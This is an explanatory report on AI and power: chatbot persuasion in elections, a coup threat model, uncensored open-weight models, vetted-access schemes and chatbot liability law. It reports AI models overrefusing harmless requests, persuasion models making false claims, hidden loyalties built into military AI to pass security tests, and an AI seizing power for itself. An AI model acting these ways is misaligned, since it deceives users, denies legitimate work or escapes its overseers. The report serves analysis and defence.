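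The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 5,800 people took part, and another 500 discussed a local American ballot measure, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. A model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

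Here too the models made false claims, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the models made more false claims when arguing for the political right.

Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. The *Science* participants were paid, though they could have stopped after two exchanges and usually went on for seven. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to argue politics with a chatbot at length, which again raises the problem of distribution.

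Reaching voters is much easier for a company whose assistant people already use. Suppose a campaign gets one voter in a hundred to talk to its chatbot, and the conversation changes the vote of four in every hundred who do (both figures are invented). The chatbot changes 4 votes in 10,000. If half the electorate uses the same assistant, and its owner makes it argue for one candidate with equal success, it changes 200 votes in 10,000. If those voters switch from one candidate to the other in a two-candidate race, the margin shifts by four percentage points, enough to decide many elections. Outsiders could test the assistant for such a bias, and many users would object if they found one, but a slight bias spread over millions of conversations would be harder to prove.

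### The argument about coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the worry about control over AI much further in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who may refuse or warn somebody. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders and soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building.

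If AI could do these people's jobs, a small group might no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems, which would pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could have sole use of an AI far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and his co-authors are considering AI that is more capable than people at most kinds of work, and they think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

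The argument has little to do with dangerous answers. Anyone can buy Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, published in 1968, but very few of its readers can have taken over a country, because that requires officers who will follow them. A frank assistant could adapt the book's advice to a particular capital, but the user would still have to find those officers.

The cases from China and Russia also suggest that these operations are limited mainly by staff, who can be unreliable. The Chinese programme needed hundreds of people, and one of them revealed much of it by pasting reports into an American company's chatbot. The Russian operatives exaggerated their achievements to their superiors. A ruler with a capable AI running on private computers would need fewer employees, so fewer people could leak information or exaggerate results.

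So far, AI can replace only some of the people needed to seize power. It can read messages, write propaganda and draft orders, but somebody still has to arrest people and hold buildings. A coup is like the chains of steps described earlier, which fail if one step is missing. Soldiers can still refuse to take part, unless armies hand most of their weapons over to AI. The more immediate danger is probably to people who already live under a dictatorship, where the police will make the arrests but there are too few people to read messages and listen to conversations.

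A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to hand the power over, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. An AI with aims of its own might then take power for itself. This risk should deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious, and the outcome could be worse for everyone else.

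Refusals matter more in this argument than in the Takaichi case, where ChatGPT was an adviser the user could ignore. If AI systems ran the ministries and flew the drones, a model that refused to take part in a coup would act as the soldiers did in Moscow, whereas an unrestricted model would obey whoever controlled it. The argument is untested because nobody has staged such a coup, but it gives a reason for training models to refuse some orders even from their owners.

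### Everyone's tool or a few people's

Open access to AI models helps people who want to control others. The Chinese police, for example, can use an open-weight model when ChatGPT refuses. Small organisations can also use persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to nine, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

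Dissidents and journalists could use the same models, for instance to translate leaked files or spot a fake think tank. But equal access doesn't give them equal power, because governments hold data that they lack. A government that has both travel bookings and police records, for example, could use a model to compare them.

Exclusive access avoids some of these problems but creates the danger that Davidson and his co-authors fear most. If only one company or government has the most capable AI, nobody else can check what it is doing or match it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful groups with private access to the best persuasion techniques could gain a large advantage in shaping public opinion.

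Monitoring can likewise expose repression or assist it. OpenAI could expose the Chinese user only because it can see what people type into ChatGPT. It can also see a dissident's conversations, and a government with power over the company might demand them. An unmonitored assistant would protect dissidents from such demands, but it would also hide its use by secret police.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a middle course in which several independent parties have access to the most capable systems and governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Developers should also train their models not to assist a coup and let auditors check for hidden loyalties. This would keep dangerous abilities out of the public's hands without giving any one group sole use of them. The hard part is enforcing these limits on heads of government and AI company executives, who are best placed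 to remove the rules.

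## Models without refusals, and frank answers for vetted users

The Chinese police could use an open-weight model when ChatGPT refused, and so can anyone else. People who have a model's files can also alter it so that it no longer refuses requests. An altered model on a private computer is the nearest real thing to Leinster's Joe, although it makes mistakes and users have to seek it out. But nobody can monitor its users or switch off every copy.

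### Thousands of copies

Most altered models circulate on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 of them there by September 2025, out of more than two million models of all kinds. People had downloaded them at least 43.1 million times, compared with 38.4 million downloads for a single popular unaltered model. One enthusiast can account for many downloads. Some of the 8,608 may not be altered, because the search also picked up models labelled "roleplay".

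10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026 and, separately, 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Late in 2025, new software automated the process of altering a model, and the number of new altered models, excluding copies, rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher estimate of use, with 11,598 models downloaded an average of more than 15,000 times each. But it includes any model that lacks safeguards, including some whose makers never added any. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads.

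The alterations mostly remove refusals. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. Small models sometimes complied as often as models several times their size. A model that complies can still give useless instructions, so the danger also depends on how capable these models are.

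### How far behind they are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) made this comparison on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

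The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry reports a later comparison by the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The following table compares these results with two measures of general ability, Raschka's and an earlier one by Epoch AI.

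| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | About 4 |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December | General | About 3 |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up. The true gap may be larger, because companies also have private models that outsiders can't test. Public tests may also overstate open-weight models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that they were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions.

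A model several months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, which Barry ranks as the best open-weight model for hacking. Browser makers sometimes publish the code that repairs a security fault before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 identified faults in Firefox from such repairs, then wrote working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

However, the most capable open-weight models may be too large for a home computer. According to 10a Labs, about 41 per cent of the altered models are small enough to run easily on a laptop or a home graphics card. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models of that size match the best closed models within a year. Someone with a laptop is therefore up to a year behind, while someone who rents servers may be only a few months behind. Altering a model doesn't seem to widen these gaps much, since the experiments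 Sokhansanj reviews found little loss of general ability.

### Signs of criminal use

It is easier to find out what people build with altered models than what they do with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It used an AI model to sort them, which classed 411, a quarter, as malicious by design, for example because they write malware or help with fraud. Nobody checked the sorting for accuracy, so the true share could be quite different. The largest group, 37 per cent, were general-purpose chatbots.

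Sex seems to be a much more common purpose than hacking. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions that developers attach to their models and found 3,446 that mentioned sexual or other adult role-play, compared with 413 that mentioned offensive hacking. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. In those cases the output is itself the abusive material, so the user faces none of the later obstacles that stop a would-be poisoner.

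On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards. Experienced members were showing newcomers how to build their own versions of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a republished NPR report, adds anecdotes. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research bombing a building, and when a member of a cybercrime forum wanted to make scam calls, another member recommended altering a model.

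All this shows interest, but not how many people committed a crime they couldn't have committed otherwise. The lack of known cases doesn't show that altered models are harmless either, since no company keeps a record of the chats. However, the study of 160 forum discussions described earlier found that most users were trying to get mainstream models to cooperate. They may have preferred a capable model that sometimes refuses to a weaker one that never does.

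Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information than about encouragement. He told NPR that some altered models respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, which could lead a lonely person further towards violence. ChatGPT allegedly did something similar in the Tumbler Ridge case, despite having more safeguards than an altered model.

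### The case for models that never refuse

The developer Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, made an early case for such models in May 2023. He accepts that a public chatbot should resist explaining how to make bombs. But he gives four reasons why people should also be able to have a model that doesn't:

- **Culture:** Refusals reflect particular values, which he describes as those of American popular culture with a liberal bias. Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans each deserve a model of their own.
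- **Lawful uses:** A novelist needs villains who murder and torture, and adults may want erotic stories. Someone may also be curious about how a bomb works without ever wanting to build one.
- **Ownership:** "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and his car don't argue with him, so his software shouldn't either.
- **Composability:** People who want to give a model their own values need one without somebody else's values to start from.

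His complaint about culture had a technical basis. Developers of many open models at the time trained them on answers written by ChatGPT, so the models picked up its refusals, and OpenAI's judgements spread to software that OpenAI hadn't made. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded Hartford's work, according to 404 Media.

Other advocates worry more about the concentration of power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power, and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will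 keep their power permanently. He regards a model as a tool, like a search engine, that criminals will naturally use too.

Privacy is another reason to run a model at home. AISI, which studies the dangers of these models, also lists benefits, including that they send no data back to their developer and that the developer can't change or withdraw them. A dissident might value both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants without a phone signal. These are good arguments for open weights, but neither project seems to need a model that never refuses.

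People who investigate crime sometimes need a model without refusals. Hunter says the police could use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks, and security researchers have to write attacks to test defences.

Hartford's argument from ownership is weaker than it appears. The owner of a car still needs a licence to drive it and has to obey speed limits, because a car can injure other people. His argument about lawful uses is much stronger, but it mostly supports models with fewer and better refusals rather than models with none. A novelist, for example, can describe a poisoning convincingly without a working recipe. Hartford could reply that somebody still has to decide which refusals are good, and that he doesn't trust OpenAI to do it.

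### How often models refuse harmless requests

Advocates are right that models refuse some harmless requests. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. The questions were meant to confuse models, so ordinary users would have met such refusals less often. The difference between the two models shows that a developer can avoid many needless refusals without removing refusals altogether.

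The problem remains in subjects where harmless and harmful requests look alike. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked virology and toxicology work that could also be used for a weapon. The purpose of the change was to stop blocking innocent people, so Anthropic had evidently concluded that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Because Anthropic controls the model, it could loosen the rules and could reverse the change if it caused trouble.

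Programmers have similar complaints. In *Cyber blocks*, a post on a forum for users of the programming tool Cursor, a developer of security software writes that Claude Opus 4.8 blocked most of their requests. This is only one person's account, but a tool that often blocks requests gives its users a good reason to try an open-weight model.

### The case against

A company can correct a mistake in a closed model, but not in one that people have already downloaded. AISI points out that once a company releases the weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

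Removing altered models from a website does little once other people have copied them. According to 10a Labs, Hugging Face no longer hosts the account behind 936 of the compressed models, yet copies of them still circulate. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his software available if websites start removing altered models. It may be possible to slow distribution somewhat, because three accounts produced 52 per cent of all the compressed copies. But those accounts repackage models that others have published, so someone else could take over the work.

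Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. AISI also met little resistance when it ran hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can download the models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can. His point fits South Korea's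 financial firms, many of which had security deficiencies.

The case against models without refusals is weaker for crimes that need no expert help. An altered model gives almost no help to someone stealing a Kia, and keeping the model's weights secret would not prevent the theft. A fair judgement therefore has to be made separately for each crime.

### What counts as evidence of added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on open models was cited earlier, propose a way to do this. They ask anyone who claims that open models increase a danger to work through six steps:

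1. Say exactly what the threat is, and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show how much open models add to the risk, given those defences and compared with what people could do anyway.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

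They then reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most of the research had not established the marginal risk. For example, researchers might test whether a model could write a phishing email, but not whether phishing was already easy or whether a filter would catch the email.

In one of their two worked examples, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software faults to be low at the time, partly because defenders could search too. In the other, they judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because the models made such images easier to produce and the victims had few defences. The software assessment is now out of date, because GLM-5.3 wrote attacks from Firefox's repairs, which a 2024 model couldn't have done. Researchers need to repeat the assessment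 as models improve.

The framework can miss how much risk has built up when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open-weight model makes an attack 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did (an invented figure). No single release would look alarming, but after ten the chance of success would be about six times as high. Developers could see the total increase by comparing each release with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022.

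### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to biological threats. This simulates an attacker who has the weights and a skilled team.

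Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. gpt-oss was slightly better than other open-weight models at some of the biology tasks but didn't greatly advance what was already possible. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Few attackers could match OpenAI's skill and computing power, so the test is much more demanding than checking whether the original model refuses. But it covers only the methods and tools available in 2025. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can now combine it with better methods and tools, and OpenAI can't recall the model if the result is worse than expected. The comparison with other open-weight models also has the weakness just described, since each company can point to what its rivals have already released.

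### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so anyone who removes the refusals can get at it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch.

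The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did as well as before on unrelated subjects. The filtering added less than one per cent to the computing needed for training. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, using up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

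The main limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. A determined expert could collect the right papers and ask the model to explain them. That is harder for a novice, who doesn't know which papers matter, so filtering may work best against the people who would gain most from an assistant. The models were also small, and larger ones might work out more of the missing knowledge from the data that remains.

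Filtering out dangerous knowledge works better for biology than for most crime, because the knowledge behind a pandemic virus is specialised and a model can write essays and software without it. But a model that writes good software will probably know enough to write some malware, and one that writes a persuasive business letter can also write a scam. Filtering out the ability to flatter a lonely teenager would also remove much of a model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation.

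### One model under two names

Vetted access is meant to keep the benefits of frank answers while limiting who can get them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announces one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

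The arrangement began in cybersecurity in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that protect the world's most important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the aim was to give them time to repair faults before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and telecommunications companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports Anthropic's estimate that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

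A dispute in June showed how much such a scheme depends on knowing who the users are. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreigners from using them. Anthropic couldn't immediately check users' identities, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Techzine reports. Both were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the trick that prompted the ban "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known trick and doesn't show how well the filter will block new ones.

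Even for approved users, Mythos is far from an unrestricted assistant. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels of access. An earlier version of its rules distinguished work that defenders need, such as writing an attack to test a system, from work with almost no innocent purpose, such as developing ransomware. Vetted users could apply to have the blocks on defensive work lifted, but the ordinary application couldn't unlock ransomware development.

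OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who has enrolled in it, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's programme is much like it. In the document that accompanied GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also announced special access for selected life scientists.

### Who is left out

Some people who do legitimate work have no way to prove it. The cybersecurity programme is open only to paying customers, which excludes students and volunteers who use the free version of Claude. The Cursor user who complained of constant blocks tried to apply, but Anthropic referred them to Cursor, and Cursor replied that it would offer the programme to large business customers first.

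Privacy is another obstacle. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form listed as ineligible any organisation whose contract forbids Anthropic to keep its data. Anthropic presumably wants records so that it can investigate abuse, but some of these organisations may have the strictest duties of secrecy. Techzine notes that an identity check for individual users can involve scanning an official document and measuring the face. People who distrust AI companies are unlikely to give them this data in exchange for franker answers.

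The security researcher Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the scheme to the checks banks make on new customers. American law made banks responsible for what criminals did with their accounts, so banks had to find out who their customers were. Similarly, an AI company would tie risky research to a named person and employer. That should deter some people, because they would be easy to trace.

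But an identity check can't show what someone intends. The criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations only claimed to be a security tester, and a demand for proof might have stopped them. The alleged ringleader in Seoul, however, had spent three years testing clients' systems and might have passed. A vetted employee can also turn dishonest later, or someone else can get their password, so the company has to keep monitoring people after it approves them.

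There seem to be no public figures on how many vetted users have abused their access, how many honest applicants the companies reject, or how many attacks the programmes have prevented. Anthropic's reasoning about giving defenders a head start is plausible, but how long the head start lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. If they trail by six or seven months in hacking, one of them could have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026, though AISI warned that the usual gap might not apply to such a large jump in ability.

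Open-weight models have already caught up in general ability with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whose underlying model Anthropic treated as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, matches Fable 5's general score in Raschka's comparison, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher. A general score doesn't measure how well a model can help make weapons, and the open-weight models may be much weaker at that. If they aren't, someone Anthropic turned away in the summer could download an equally capable model by the winter without applying to anyone.

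## Who is liable when instructions are used in a crime

When someone commits a crime with an AI assistant's help, the victims may want to sue the company that made the assistant, and prosecutors may want to charge that company. American courts faced a similar question about liability for a book in the 1990s.

### A manual for murder

The publisher Paladin Enterprises sold *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry in order to receive the two million dollars Trevor had won in a settlement for his injuries. Police found a copy of the book in Perry's apartment. The appeal court's opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (Luttig, 1997) lists more than a dozen points where Perry followed the book, from finding a client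 to getting rid of the gun.

The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin's only defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. To get a ruling on that question alone, it conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire, and that it had helped Perry commit these murders.

The first court agreed, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected people who advocate breaking the law unless they incite others to do so imminently. According to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Hit Man Manual*, the first court held that the book "merely advocates or teaches murder".

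The appeals court reversed that decision. Luttig reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for lawbreaking in the abstract, while Paladin had given criminals practical help. People who help with a crime don't escape liability just because their help consists of words. He cited earlier rulings against a seller of instructions for making illegal drugs, speakers who taught audiences to file false tax returns, and the suppliers of a computer program for recording illegal bets.

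He also accepted that the First Amendment may protect a publisher who merely knows, or could foresee, that someone might misuse its information. Without that protection, anyone who publishes to a large general audience would have to fear a lawsuit over innocent work.

The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal and the families' case headed for trial. Paladin settled in May 1999 and stopped selling the book, and the families received several million dollars. No jury considered how much the book had contributed to the crime, and copies of the text continued to circulate online.

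The case shows that the legal test for help differs from the one used in the laboratory trials. A person can be guilty of aiding a murder even if the killer would have managed without them, so prosecutors don't have to prove uplift. But they usually have to prove that the helper meant to help, and few publishers will concede such intent again.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. But under the Atomic Energy Act, such information can be secret even if a private citizen works it out alone.

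In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might save another country time. He weighed the damage to the magazine's freedom of speech if he wrongly blocked the article against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

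That September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge had been right. The magazine printed the article in November.

### Intent and ordinary knowledge

Since 1999, a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), has made it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. The statute also prohibits teaching this information to a particular person while knowing that the person intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry teacher who explains explosives to a class without that intent or knowledge does not violate the statute, even if a pupil later builds a bomb.

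The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that broader bans are difficult because most information that helps criminals also helps other people. A description of how burglars defeat a lock is useful to householders, locksmiths and perhaps detective novelists, and a ban would take it from all of them. Volokh also distrusts tests of intent for general publications, because juries would have to guess at an author's motives and might punish people for unpopular opinions.

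He would therefore allow restrictions in three situations:

- The speaker tells a few people whom they know to be likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with someone else's password.
- It could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

The third exception fits what companies already do, since they restrict answers about biology most strictly. The first is more awkward for them because a chatbot, unlike a book sent to thousands of strangers, answers one person, who may have just explained what the answer is for. A human adviser who kept helping after hearing that explanation could hardly claim the protection Luttig wanted for general publishers.

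### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if that bot were a person, they would be charged" as a principal in first-degree murder, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

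ChatGPT isn't a person, and a corporation normally has a guilty state of mind only if people who work for it do. In his first subpoena, Uthmeier asked which staff had designed and enforced OpenAI's policies, according to News From The States. That is a sensible place to look for a guilty state of mind, although designing a policy badly is far from wanting to help a murderer.

None of the claims in the civil suit that Florida filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a crime to happen. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of having "aided and abetted" mass shooters,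 but the claims concern careless design, false assurances of safety and the collection of children's data. A court can impose up to 10,000 dollars for each wilful violation of Florida's consumer protection law.

To prove negligence, the state has to show that OpenAI's carelessness contributed substantially to the harm. The complaint alleges that, minutes before the killings began, ChatGPT explained the Glock handgun used in them. However, WLRN reported that the answer was about a shotgun's safety. If the answer was about a gun that killed nobody, the state would have a much harder time showing that it contributed to the deaths.

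OpenAI moved the civil suit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September the federal court returned the case to state court without deciding who was right. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) explains that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the claims under state consumer law, even though some of them rest on violations of a federal law.

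On 8 September Uthmeier also proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal suggests he isn't sure existing law is enough. If a company could be guilty without intent, its safest course would be to refuse every question a criminal might ask, even when it came from a novelist or a locksmith.

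Three weeks later he asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes a motion that relies heavily on misbehaving AI agents, including a breach at Hugging Face and attempted hacks of US government websites. It also quotes OpenAI's support for outside limits, arguing that the company has asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

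Like the government in the Progressive case, Florida wants to prevent a danger in advance, and a court will probably want strong evidence before it stops a company's research. An order against new models is also a poor remedy for the shooting, because it would leave existing models in use, and the answers Florida complains of came from a model released before April 2025. The evidence about agents is more relevant to future models but has little to do with a student asking about a gun.

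There seems to have been no public ruling on the motion yet, and no criminal charge against OpenAI. The civil suit remains in Florida state court.

### Is an answer speech or a product?

In its complaint, Florida calls ChatGPT a product with a defective design. If the courts agree, the state can win without proving carelessness. Under the complaint's two tests, ChatGPT is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits.

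American courts have usually refused to treat the contents of a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable, because product liability law covers objects, not ideas. But it noted that other courts had treated air navigation charts as products, and thought faulty software might also be a product.

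ChatGPT produces sentences, as an author does, but it is also software that a company designs, tests and sells. In one early case, a mother sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and let claims about its design proceed. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), listing civil liability alongside regulation as a threat to free expression. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

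Whether instructions are labeled speech matters much more for companies that never intended any harm than for those that deliberately help criminals. Paladin, for example, could be liable for deliberately helping criminals even though it was publishing speech.

The encouragement alleged in the Tumbler Ridge complaint is a better example of a design defect than a true answer about a gun. OpenAI could have removed the encouragement through training without withholding useful information from anyone, but many lawful gun owners need the same answer, and a manual would give it.

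### Can a company intend what its model writes?

Nobody at OpenAI chose the words that ChatGPT sent to Ikner, and probably nobody there had read his messages before the attack. The Supreme Court ruled on a related question in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. The companies knew in general that the group used their services and hadn't done enough to remove it. The court held unanimously that this didn't make them liable without some conscious and blameworthy participation in the attack.

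A chatbot company can rely on that decision, but the comparison is imperfect because Twitter carried messages that terrorists wrote to each other, whereas ChatGPT composes advice for a particular user. A court could decide that a company knows whatever its users tell its software, which would make OpenAI responsible for knowing an enormous number of things that no employee has seen. If the court instead counted only what employees know, a company could protect itself by making sure that none of them read users' conversations.

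Since January 2026, a company facing a civil suit in California can't defend itself by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the system's output contributed to the harm.

### The immunity for online platforms

OpenAI has another possible defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. If a forum member posts instructions for a bomb, for example, victims generally can't sue the forum as though it had written them. But the protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

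The plaintiffs have the better argument here, since ChatGPT writes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who drafted the law, have both said it doesn't cover such systems. OpenAI can reply that a model only recombines other people's writing to answer the user's prompt. That argument is fairly convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it helps someone repair a particular gun part.

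Whether Section 230 applies affects Florida's criminal investigation as well as the civil suits, because the law can block state prosecutions and civil claims. It does not affect federal criminal law.

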